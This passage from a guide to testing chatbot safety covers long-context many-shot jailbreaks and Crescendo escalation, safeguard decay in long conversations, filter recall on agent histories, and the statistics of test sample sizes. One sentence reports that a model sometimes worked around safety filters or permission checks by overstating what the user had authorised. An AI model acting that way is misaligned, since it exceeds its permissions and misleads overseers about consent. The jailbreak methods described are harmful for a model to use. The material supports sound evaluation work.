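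Later models resist the attack better, though not completely. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, increased the number of examples from 32 to 256. The success rate rose to 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. Two small open models did much worse. Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 63.5% with 64 examples, and Qwen2.5 7B climbed from 22.0% to 39.5%. (Elsewhere in the paper, 39.5% is Qwen's rate with only 32 examples, so the exact figures deserve caution.)

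With 32 examples, the attack succeeded about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the same goals, Crescendo, the gradual escalation method, succeeded 46% of the time on GPT-4o and 57% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For these models, at least, a developer with a small budget would learn more from testing with an adaptive conversation. The models date from 2024 or 2025, so these results are a poor guide to the newest systems.

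Researchers disagree about why the attack works. Chen and colleagues found that as they added examples, a model's internal representation of one harmful request moved step by step away from the region associated with refusal and towards the region for harmless requests. They interpret the examples as a temporary form of harmful training.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, concluded that the length of the context matters more than its content. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful dialogues, harmless dialogues, one dialogue repeated over and over, ordinary prose, or meaningless placeholder text, and then sent one of 50 requests that the models refused when sent alone. On Llama models, harmless dialogues overcame refusals at least as well as harmful ones, which is hard to explain if harmful content causes the effect. But most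 of these tests also included a malicious instruction at the start. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full, so the results don't show that a long harmless document makes a model unsafe by itself.

Kim and colleagues also found that success peaked at about 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. With prose as filler, the early peak came at roughly 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. A developer that tested only an empty context and a full one could miss the early peak.

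### Conversations that last for hours

Safeguards can weaken in long conversations even without an attacker. Someone who sends one message a minute for three hours reaches 180 turns, or 180,000 tokens at 1,000 tokens a turn. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

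Anthropic has published scores for short and longer conversations side by side. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* gives the share of appropriate responses in three tests about suicide and self-harm:

| Model | One message with clear risk | Several turns | Continuing a real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
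| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 score 1.4 points apart on single messages and 30 points apart over several turns. A developer with only the single-message scores would have thought the two models about equally safe. The multi-turn test also uses different scenarios and has stricter demands, such as asking clarifying questions and offering help without being overbearing, so the drop within each row can't be attributed to length alone.

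For the last column, Anthropic used real conversations that users had shared as feedback, in which older Claude models had sometimes responded badly. It had the new model write the next reply, a method it calls prefilling. The new model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change course. The test measures how well a model recovers from a bad conversation, so a model whose own conversations never go wrong might still do poorly.

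The models recovered much less often in conversations where an older model may have flattered the user or agreed too readily. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of those and Haiku 4.5 in 37%, although both had scored far better than Opus 4.1 in simulated conversations that tested for flattery from the start. Anthropic attributes the low scores partly to a trade-off between warmth and pushback.

OpenAI followed its statement with its own tests. For *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it built a set of long conversations from real scenarios, chosen because models were likely to fail on them. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in these conversations. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Even a 5% failure rate could affect many people at that scale, though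 the failure rate on these hard cases overstates the rate in ordinary use.

Disagreement among human graders limits how precise such scores can be. The clinicians who rated the model's responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. A three-point gap between scores for short and long conversations could easily come from a change of grader.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If a model had responded safely 40% of the time, a 50% improvement could mean a relative increase to 60% or a rise of 50 percentage points to 90%.

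Some harms take longer to develop than any single conversation lasts. Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that emotional dependence, for example, builds over months and that fixed pre-release tests cannot detect it even in principle. They suggest measuring how long people take to end a session, how often they come back, and whether the chatbot replaces human contact. Developers can measure these only after release. Before release, they can at least vary the simulated user's age, since Williams and Scurrell find that vulnerability peaks in the young and the old, while most tests assume a typical adult.

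### Agents, tool outputs and filters

An agent's context grows mostly with text that neither the user nor the model wrote. If the pharmacy's chatbot can order refills, its context fills with stock lists, delivery records and error messages. A customer's early request to "ask me before you order anything" may end up 100,000 tokens back. Any of the added text could also contain a hidden instruction.

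Testers should look for agents that exceed their permissions. The Mythos 5.1 system card reports that Anthropic, while monitoring its own use of the model, found rare cases (fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses) in which the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. There is no evidence linking these cases to long histories, but a long history gives an agent more opportunity to lose track of what the user allowed. The card lists long context under capabilities, not among its safety tests.

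Filters need the same tests, because a filter that works on a short message may miss the same content in a long history. Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025), in *AprielGuard*, compared a filter from the software company ServiceNow with others on public benchmarks of prompts and conversations, and then on agent histories of up to 32,000 tokens. The table gives recall, the share of harmful items that each filter caught:

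| Filter | Public benchmarks | Agent histories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 68% | 23% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 90% | 28% |
| Qwen3Guard (strict setting) | 94% | 25% |
| AprielGuard | 89% | 77% |

The two columns differ in content as well as length, since agent histories also contain tool calls and execution records that look unlike a chat. ServiceNow also built the agent test and trained AprielGuard on agent workflows, which favours its own filter. Still, a company that chose Qwen3Guard for its 94% and used it to filter an agent's activity could miss three in four harmful histories.

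The team also ran AprielGuard on a long-context set of 282 items, including incident reports and long conversations, with any harmful content placed at varying depths. Of these, 164 had 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, 39 had 16,000 to 24,000, and 79 had 24,000 to 32,000. AprielGuard can give a verdict directly or write out its reasoning first. It caught 96% of safety risks without reasoning and 78% with it. About half the items were harmful, so it missed roughly six without reasoning and 31 with it. On the public benchmarks the two modes were only two points apart, so a test on short inputs would not have revealed the larger gap on long ones.

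Even this set covers only part of what the pharmacy needs. Its longest items are 32,000 tokens, less than a sixth of the length of the drug manual. AprielGuard's training data also ran to 32,000 tokens, so the set doesn't test the filter on inputs longer than those it was trained on.

Some filters have short context windows. Llama Prompt Guard 2 accepts 512 tokens at a time, so Kasundra and colleagues cut longer inputs into overlapping pieces and used the highest score from any piece. This can't catch a harmful request whose parts fall in different pieces, and it raises more false alarms on longer inputs. An input of 32,000 tokens makes at least 63 pieces, so a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces would flag about 47% of harmless inputs of that length if its errors were independent (1 − 0.99⁶³ ≈ 0.47). In the agent test, Prompt Guard flagged 71% of the harmless histories.

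### A paired test for length

Most of the results above compare different questions in short and long contexts, or change the content along with the length. A paired test avoids this by sending each request twice, once in an otherwise empty context and once with *N* tokens of filler. Everything else stays the same, including the chatbot's standing instructions. If *y* is 1 when the judge finds a failure and 0 when it doesn't, the effect of the filler over *n* requests is

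$$\Delta(N,p,f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i(N,p,f) - y_i(0)\,\big]$$

Here *p* is the position of the request in the filler and *f* is the type of filler. Testers compute Δ for every combination in a grid.

Suppose the pharmacy sends 200 questions about doses. The chatbot fails on ten with an empty context and on 24 with 100,000 tokens of the drug manual. Six questions fail both times, so 18 fail only in the long context and four only in the short one. The measured effect of the long context is 14 more failures, or seven percentage points. If the testers had used different questions for the two lengths, harder questions in the long set could have produced the same gap. Some of the 22 changed verdicts will be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. Testers can estimate how many by running the empty-context test twice and counting the verdicts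 that change.

The filler should match the four situations: related documents, question-and-answer examples, earlier conversation and tool output. The grid should include several short lengths as well as the longest input the product accepts, because Kim and colleagues found early peaks. Fu and colleagues saw little effect from the position of their fragments, but position mattered a great deal when Chen and colleagues tried to defend Llama 3.1 8B by adding a single example of a refusal to a many-shot attack. The attack succeeded 58.0% of the time with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end, after the request.

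The grid also needs a harmless instruction at the same lengths. The pharmacy could tell its chatbot to end every reply with the branch's phone number, and then count how often the number is missing. Together, the two rules help to explain a failure:

| Dosing rule in long contexts | Phone number in long contexts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails more often | Still there | Safe behaviour in particular weakens with length |
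| Fails more often | Missing more often | The chatbot loses track of its instructions in general |
| Holds | Missing more often | Refusals come from training, or the chatbot no longer finds the question |
| Holds | Still there | No sign of an effect at this length |

The right fix depends on the cause. If the chatbot loses track of instructions in general, repeating them near the end of the context may be enough. If only the dosing rule fails, the pharmacy probably needs a better filter or a different model. The third row needs another check, using a question that the label answers, to see whether the chatbot still finds what the customer asked.

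### Shortened histories and memory

When a long conversation reaches the model's input limit, or costs more than the company wants to pay, products drop the oldest turns, replace them with a summary, or delete old tool outputs, so the model no longer has the full conversation. If a customer said at turn three that she takes a blood thinner, and the summary mentions only "questions about headaches", the chatbot may recommend a painkiller that is dangerous for her.

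Safety instructions can disappear in the same way. According to the Claude Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic found some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm and largely fixed them by updating the system prompt, the standing instructions used on its website. A product that cut or paraphrased those instructions would lose part of the protection. Most products resend their standing instructions in full, but restrictions that a user or colleague adds later often exist only in the conversation history.

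When a product shortens a long conversation by summarising it, each summary can drop an earlier instruction. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping an instruction, the instruction has about a 60% chance of surviving ten of them (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). To detect this, a test has to run past the point where the product starts to shorten the history. Testers can state an instruction early, fill the context until the product has written several summaries, and then make a request that the instruction forbids. They should also save the exact text the model received, since the transcript on the customer's screen won't show what the summaries dropped.

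Memory across sessions can preserve safety information as well as lose it. A request that looks harmless on its own may follow subtle signs of harmful intent in an earlier conversation. To help models recognise such cases, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. On GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved safe responses across conversations by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm.

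In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a wrong note could make the chatbot suspicious of someone who has done nothing unusual. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in everyday chats, but rare false notes would hardly affect that result. Testers should therefore plant false and outdated notes too, and check that the chatbot still answers harmless requests.

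In a product with memory, a new conversation may carry over information from earlier ones. Testers therefore have to clear the memory between attempts if they want the attempts to be independent, and keep it to test whether an attacker can spread a request over several days.

### What long tests cost

Long conversations cost more than their number of messages suggests, because the model processes the whole history again at every turn. If each turn adds *a* tokens, a conversation of *T* turns processes

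$$a\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. At 1,000 tokens a turn, 50 turns come to about 1.3 million tokens and 200 turns to about 20 million. Four conversations of 50 turns use the same interaction budget as one of 200, but only a quarter of the tokens. And these figures cover only the target. A simulated user and a judge that both reread the history at every turn would triple them, so it saves a lot to have the judge score each new reply and read the full transcript once at the end.

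Caching lowers the price by letting a provider store its processing of the start of an input and reuse it when the next input starts with the same text, as happens in a growing conversation. If stored tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 50-turn conversation costs as much as about 170,000 ordinary tokens, and the 200-turn conversation as much as about 2.2 million. The longer one is still about 13 times as expensive, because rereading the history remains the largest part of the cost.

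Caching doesn't shorten the context, so long-context tests are still needed. It also stops saving money when the beginning of the input changes, as it does when a product replaces old turns with a summary. Cached text usually expires, so a test that imitates a customer's long pauses may cost full price again.

Prefilling takes even less compute. Testers can load a saved 200-turn history of 200,000 tokens and ask for one reply, which processes about 1% as many tokens as running all 200 turns. They can also send 20 different final questions after the same history and process that history in full only once. Because the 20 replies share the same history, they provide less evidence than 20 separate conversations would. Testers also can't learn from a saved history whether the new model would have let the conversation reach that point, so they still need some full-length runs.

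With lengths of 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 200,000 tokens, three positions, four types of filler and 100 questions, the paired grid processes about 340 million tokens, or twice that if the harmless instruction needs separate runs. The lower figure is about the same as 17 conversations of 200 turns. Caching helps most when the question comes after the filler, because the inputs then start with the same text. The pharmacy could save money by comparing all four types of filler at a single length and then running the other lengths and positions only with the type that gave the worst results.

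## How many conversations a test needs

Suppose a tester holds 100 conversations, each with a different goal, and the pharmacy's chatbot fails in 11. Another 100 conversations of the same kind might well produce eight failures, or 15, even if the chatbot hasn't changed. The pharmacy therefore needs to know which true failure rates could plausibly have produced its result.

### What a measured rate supports

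A confidence interval gives that range. At a true rate of 5.6%, 100 conversations would produce 11 or more failures only 2.5% of the time. At a true rate of 18.8%, they would produce 11 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is the range between these two rates, roughly 6% to 19%. The pharmacy can say little more than that its chatbot fails in between one in 20 and one in five conversations.

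Many reports use a quicker formula, in which *p̂* is the measured rate and *n* the number of conversations:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For 11 failures in 100 conversations, the normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 17%, which is accurate enough. Cisco used this formula for the error margins in its comparison of 15 models. The formula is unreliable when failures are rare. With no failures in 100 conversations, it gives a margin of error of zero, which wrongly implies that the chatbot never fails.

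The width of the confidence interval shrinks only with the square root of the number of conversations, so running ten times as many makes it about three times narrower. With 110 failures in 1,000 conversations, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 9% to 13%.

Comparing two systems takes even more conversations. Suppose the pharmacy adds a filter, runs a second test of 100 conversations, and counts five failures instead of 11. Even if the filter did nothing, a gap at least that large would turn up in about one comparison in eight. The pharmacy needs about 390 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 11% to 5.5%. Lower failure rates require far more. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that telling a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate takes 4,670 prompts per model. A test using HarmBench's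 400 text prompts would detect that difference less than one time in five.

These intervals account only for random sampling error. If the judge misses failures or the attacker is weak, the true failure rate can lie far outside them, no matter how many conversations the tester runs.

### When no conversation fails

A clean result also leaves a range of possible rates, and its upper end is easy to derive. If the true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

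$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. If the failure rate were above 3/*n*, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Ruling out a 1% rate takes about 300 conversations without a failure (299 exactly), and ruling out a 0.1% rate takes about 3,000 (2,995 exactly). For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

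The bound applies to failures the judge would catch. If the judge catches only 73% of real failures, 300 clean conversations rule out true failure rates above about 1.4%, not 1%.

How much evidence a clean result provides can depend heavily on which failure rates are being compared. Kaur considers a benchmark of 520 prompts with no failures. That result multiplies the odds that the model fails on 0.5% of prompts rather than 1% by about 14, but it multiplies the odds of a 0.05% failure rate rather than 0.1% by only 1.3.

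### Attempts that are not independent

All this arithmetic assumes that the outcome of one attempt does not help predict the next. Attempts within one conversation violate that assumption because they share a history. If the chatbot named a dose at turn four, it will probably name another at turn six. Variants of one prompt also violate it. For example, 20 rewordings of a question about a child's dose mostly test the same weakness, so the chatbot will tend to pass or fail them together.

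Statisticians call such a group of related attempts a cluster and measure the loss of information with the design effect:

$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1+(m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\mathrm{DEFF}}$$

Here *m* is the number of attempts in each cluster, and *n*eff is the number of independent attempts that would give the same information. The correlation *ρ* is the share of the total variation that lies between clusters. At *ρ* = 0 the attempts are independent, and at *ρ* = 1 every attempt in a cluster ends the same way, so each cluster counts as one attempt. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), using the average cluster size for *m* works reasonably well when sizes vary, and the confidence interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

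Cisco's 6,986 multi-turn attacks averaged 4.8 per conversation. With an assumed *ρ* of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3.8 × 0.3 = 2.14, so the attacks carry as much information as about 3,260 independent ones. Each model received about 466 attacks on average, equivalent to about 218 independent ones. For GPT-5.4's attack success rate of 24.68%, this widens the margin of error from 3.9 percentage points to 5.7, which is enough to change some comparisons. Nova Micro's 30.85% is 2.1 standard errors above GPT-5.4's rate if the attacks are treated as independent, but only 1.4 after the correction, so the gap could easily be chance.

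An assumed correlation of 0.3 is close to the 0.258 measured between answers to the same prompt in *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers. The study collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, and those 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. The correlation can be much higher, as in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance that generated about 45 questions from each rule. Answers to questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9, which gave a design effect of about 40. Accounting for it raised the error margin on a score from 1.2 points to 7.5. Neither is a safety test, so a developer should estimate *ρ* from its own results.

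If the aim is a reliable rate, extra budget is usually better spent on new goals than on more restarts on old ones. Under the formula, the effective sample from *k* clusters can never exceed *k*/*ρ*, however many attempts each cluster contains. If the pharmacy holds ten conversations about each of 20 medicines and *ρ* is 0.3, its 200 conversations give an effective sample of 54. Doubling the conversations per medicine raises that to only 60, while doubling the number of medicines raises it to 108.

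A tester can roughly estimate *ρ* from how the failures are spread across clusters. In the pharmacy's earlier test, 12 of 200 conversations failed, involving eight of the 20 medicines. Independent failures would have involved about nine medicines on average, and failures with a *ρ* of 0.3 about five, so the correlation looks small. For the final interval, resampling is safer than the formula. The tester draws whole clusters at random from the results, thousands of times, and measures how much the failure rate varies. *Who Gets Named* did this with whole prompts and found that drawing single answers instead would have made some intervals about a third too narrow.

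An adaptive attack is an extreme case of clustering. By Kaur's count, an expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each one after reading the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial needs a different tester or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

One such trial can still provide strong evidence if the attacker breaks unsafe models much more often than acceptable ones. In an illustration by Kaur, an attacker breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% and not 0.1%. But if the attacker also breaks 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns provide less evidence than that single one. Developers can estimate how often the attacker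 breaks unsafe models by running it against a model they know to be unsafe. The rate for acceptable models is harder to estimate, because someone first has to establish that a model is acceptable.

### What 100 or 1,000 items can support

Anthropic's August 2026 guidance on wellbeing evaluations suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests and at least 1,000 for simpler single-turn ones. It offers these numbers as a rough guide, without a derivation. The lower number for multi-turn tests presumably reflects their cost, because a pass or fail on a long conversation carries no more statistical information than a pass or fail on one reply. If the items are independent, the two sizes support the following:

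| | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Highest plausible rate after no failures | 3% | 0.3% |
| Plausible range after a measured 11% | 6% to 19% | 9% to 13% |
| Chance of seeing any failure if the true rate is 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| Drop from 11% that a second test of the same size would probably confirm | To about 1% | To about 7% |

A hundred conversations are enough to find a common failure or to separate models that differ widely. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 56% of the suicide and self-harm conversations and Opus 4.5 in 86%, a difference that would be clear with 100 conversations per model. That number would not reliably separate Opus 4.5 from Sonnet 4.5, which responded appropriately in 78%. It also cannot show that a failure is rare, since a chatbot that fails in one conversation out of 50 would pass all 100 about 13% of the time.

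Breaking results down by severity or topic leaves a much smaller sample in each group. If 100 items are split evenly across four severity levels, each level has 25, and with no failures in 25 the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 11%. Most of Cisco's results for a single model in a single content category come from five attacks each. If all five attacks failed, the success rate could still plausibly be as high as 45%, and Cisco says these samples are too small for stable conclusions about individual models. A developer that wants to make a separate claim about the most severe failures needs a full-sized test for them.

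The conversations also need to be distinct. Running 100 items ten times each produces 1,000 conversations, but the effective sample size may be only a few hundred, as with the pharmacy's medicines.

### Failures too rare to see

A popular service holds far more conversations in a day than its developer can test before release. The table below assumes ten million a day:

| True failure rate | Clean conversations needed to rule it out | Chance that 1,000 tests miss it | Failures per day |
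|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | Almost zero | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 37% | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99% | 100 |

If a failure occurs in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations will miss it about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). In a system that handles 10 million conversations a day, it would happen about 1,000 times a day. A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 test conversations can rule out only rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, and a 0.3% rate would mean 30,000 failures a day.

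Larger samples help, up to a point. OpenAI has an unreleased model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations, then counts the bad replies. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this method's limit is a failure rate of about one in 200,000 messages, and that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a million samples.

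Kinds of misbehaviour not listed in advance are harder to find. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had about 700,000 replies and set their detection threshold for new kinds at about one in 35,000. The rule of three would have given about one in 230,000. Their threshold is higher because they assumed that an audit reliably detects a new behaviour only if it appears at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once.

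Another approach is to forecast rare failures from near misses. A prompt that draws a refusal 999 times out of 1,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but it has an elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply shows the forbidden behaviour, of 0.1%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, estimate this probability *p* for every test prompt and keep the ten highest. They convert each to a score and fit a straight line:

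$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p), \qquad \ln\frac{1}{n} \approx a\,\psi_n + b$$

Here *ψ*ₙ is the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, and *a* and *b* come from the fit. Extending the line forecasts the score of the riskiest prompt in a much larger set of prompts. Every tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. Suppose that one in 100 of the pharmacy's test questions has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. The factor is then two thirds, so the forecast for the riskiest question is 4.6% among 10,000 questions and 13% among 100,000.

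Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the riskiest prompt, the method's forecasts were too low in 34% of tests, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. But they assumed that real users send the same mix of prompts as the testers, and that attackers do not adapt.

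The method did worse in a later test by other researchers. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, and measured the chance that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompts was too low for all eleven models. The paper shows that this happens when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test sample lacks. If one pharmacy customer in 5,000 asks about a dose for a pet, a sample of 900 questions will probably include no such question, and a line fitted to the other questions can't show how the chatbot would handle it.

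*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate a prompt's probability of getting a harmful reply from fewer samples. The method samples from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, then weights each reply by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered one. The weighting removes the bias, and 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. In their tests, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. The method needs access to the model's internals, so an outside tester of a closed model cannot use it.

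*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a rare behaviour occurs using only the model's replies. The method finds prompts that produce a mild level of the behaviour, searches near those for prompts that produce worse levels, and multiplies the shares that pass each step. If a tenth pass each of three steps, the estimate is one in 1,000. As few as 200 evaluations can be enough. Eshra and colleagues have so far measured only overlong and repetitive replies to prompts drawn from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

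All these methods estimate the risk of single replies. Extending them to whole conversations is harder, because the attacker's next message depends on the model's last reply.

### Spending the budget where failures appear

If two of the pharmacy's 20 medicines produce most of the failures, a tester will want to spend more time on those two. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) automates this. Its system first tests each of 12 risk categories once. After that, it often draws a random number for each category from the distribution Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1), where *f* is the number of failures in the category's *n* tests so far, and tests the category with the highest number. Categories with many failures tend to draw high numbers. Those with few tests have wide distributions, so they are still tested occasionally.

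In one adaptive run of 99 tests, the first 12 found no failures. The 13th found one, and from then on 58 of the 87 tests went to two categories. This kind of search finds many more failures than a fixed list of prompts does. With Kimi K2.6 as the target, replaying stored prompts gave failure rates between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the judge, while the adaptive runs gave rates between 8.1% and 77%.

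Those higher rates are not estimates of how often the model fails in use, as Zhang and colleagues stress, because the system deliberately seeks out the weak spots. Suppose 95% of the pharmacy's dosing questions concern adults and 5% concern children. An adaptive test of 200 conversations spends 40 on adults, with one failure, and 160 on children, with 48. The raw failure rate is 49 in 200, or 24.5%. To estimate the rate in real use, the pharmacy has to weight each category by its share of real questions:

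$$\hat p = \sum_c w_c\,\frac{f_c}{n_c} = 0.95 \times \frac{1}{40} + 0.05 \times \frac{48}{160} \approx 3.9\%$$

The corrected figure is much less precise than you would expect from 200 conversations. It depends mostly on the adult questions, where one failure in 40 is compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 13%. Searching for failures and measuring their rate require opposite ways of dividing the budget.

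Reweighting also corrects only the mix of categories. Within a category, an adaptive attacker builds new tests on the ones that worked, so even the 30% for children probably overstates the failure rate for ordinary parents' questions. The cleanest solution is to split the budget. The pharmacy could use a fixed number of randomly chosen conversations to measure the rate, use the rest for an adaptive search for as many failures as possible, and report the two results separately.

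Zhang and colleagues also tracked failure rates in seven runs, each with a different judge, as the runs grew from 15 to 285 cases. The rates fluctuated at first but moved by no more than 1.5 percentage points over the last 60 cases. They settled at very different levels, from 27.7% with one judge to 77.0% with another. A stable rate shows that more of the same testing would change the result little, but the rate can still be wrong.

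### When to stop

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tester fixed *n* before starting. Deciding from the results so far whether to continue, known as peeking, weakens the guarantee.

Suppose a tester wants to show that a chatbot fails in fewer than 1% of conversations, but its true failure rate is exactly 1%. If she plans to run 299 conversations and pass the chatbot only if none fail, she will wrongly pass it 5% of the time. If one conversation fails, she may want to continue, because one failure in 473 conversations or two in 628 would also support a bound of 1%. Each of these plans has a 5% error rate if she chooses it in advance. But if she extends the test to the next plan each time the chatbot doesn't pass, her chance of wrongly passing it rises to 7.6% with two plans and 9.3% with three.

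Starting over after every run with a failure is worse. With up to five runs in all, the chance of passing is about 22%. Developers who test, fix and retest unintentionally take the same risk, because the system gets a new chance to pass each time even if the fix did nothing. The retest also needs new conversations, since a developer may have tuned the fix to the old ones.

Stopping early also distorts measured rates. If a chatbot fails in 1% of conversations, a tester who stops at the first failure and reports a rate of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of conversations run, will report about 4.7% on average, because a chance early failure produces a very high figure. If she instead continues until she has seen a planned number of failures *k*, where *k* is at least two, and reports (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1), the estimate is right on average. If she has a good reason to stop at once, such as a failure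 so serious that the developer has to fix it before any release, she should report the failure without a rate.

Testers who want to look at the results early can plan for it. If the pharmacy's tester allows herself three looks and divides the 5% risk equally among them, the first look needs 408 clean conversations instead of 299. Those hundred or so extra conversations let her keep the option of testing further after the first look.

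Publishing the plan makes these rules harder to bend. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts, scoring rule and statistical tests before they looked at the real-world results for GPT-5.4. They improved their method after the model's release and registered the new forecasts before seeing any outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found two errors in the comparison figures, both of which had favoured their own method. They corrected the figures and published the results from every stage. In the final analysis, their method still beats one of its two rivals at the 5% significance level, but they say the result should not be called confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the data.

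## Whether test results carry over to the released system

A failure rate describes the system the tester tested, and customers may use a different one. The pharmacy's tester might send messages directly to the language model that the chain rents from its developer. Customers reach that model through a website that adds standing instructions, an output filter, a refill tool and a memory of past visits, and staff watch for misuse.

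Anthropic advises researchers to test through the same access route that their claim is about, so someone measuring risk in a consumer chatbot should not test on the API, which programs use to reach a model directly. Cisco's 15-model comparison covers only bare models. Testing a full product is harder, however. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from model to system to several interacting agents adds sources of variance to the result.

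### The bare model and the product

Testing a model without its release safeguards can overstate the risk of the released system. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the safety instructions in its website's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, in both single messages and multi-turn conversations. A filter may also block a harmful reply from the model, and account monitoring may lock out an attacker after ten messages when the test allowed 50.

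A bare-model test can also understate the risk, because it includes no refill tool to misuse and no memory in which an attacker can store half a request. The safeguards may also not be running in the released system. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering that lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026. Tests of the filters on another platform could not have revealed it. A simple check is to send a harmless message that the filter must always block through every route on a schedule, and raise an alarm if it gets an answer. Antivirus makers use a harmless standard file in the same way.

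Testing only the product can also mislead, because a good filter can hide a model that is easy to manipulate, and anyone who gets past the filter then meets little further resistance. Developers therefore need results for both the model and the product, and readers need to know which they are looking at. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Each section of their system card identifies which of the two Anthropic tested. Outside evaluators may get a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both.

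It is tempting to test the parts separately and multiply, but that works only if their failures are unrelated. If *M* is the event that the model gives forbidden advice and *F* the event that the filter misses it, then

$$P(\text{product fails}) = P(M)\,P(F \mid M)$$

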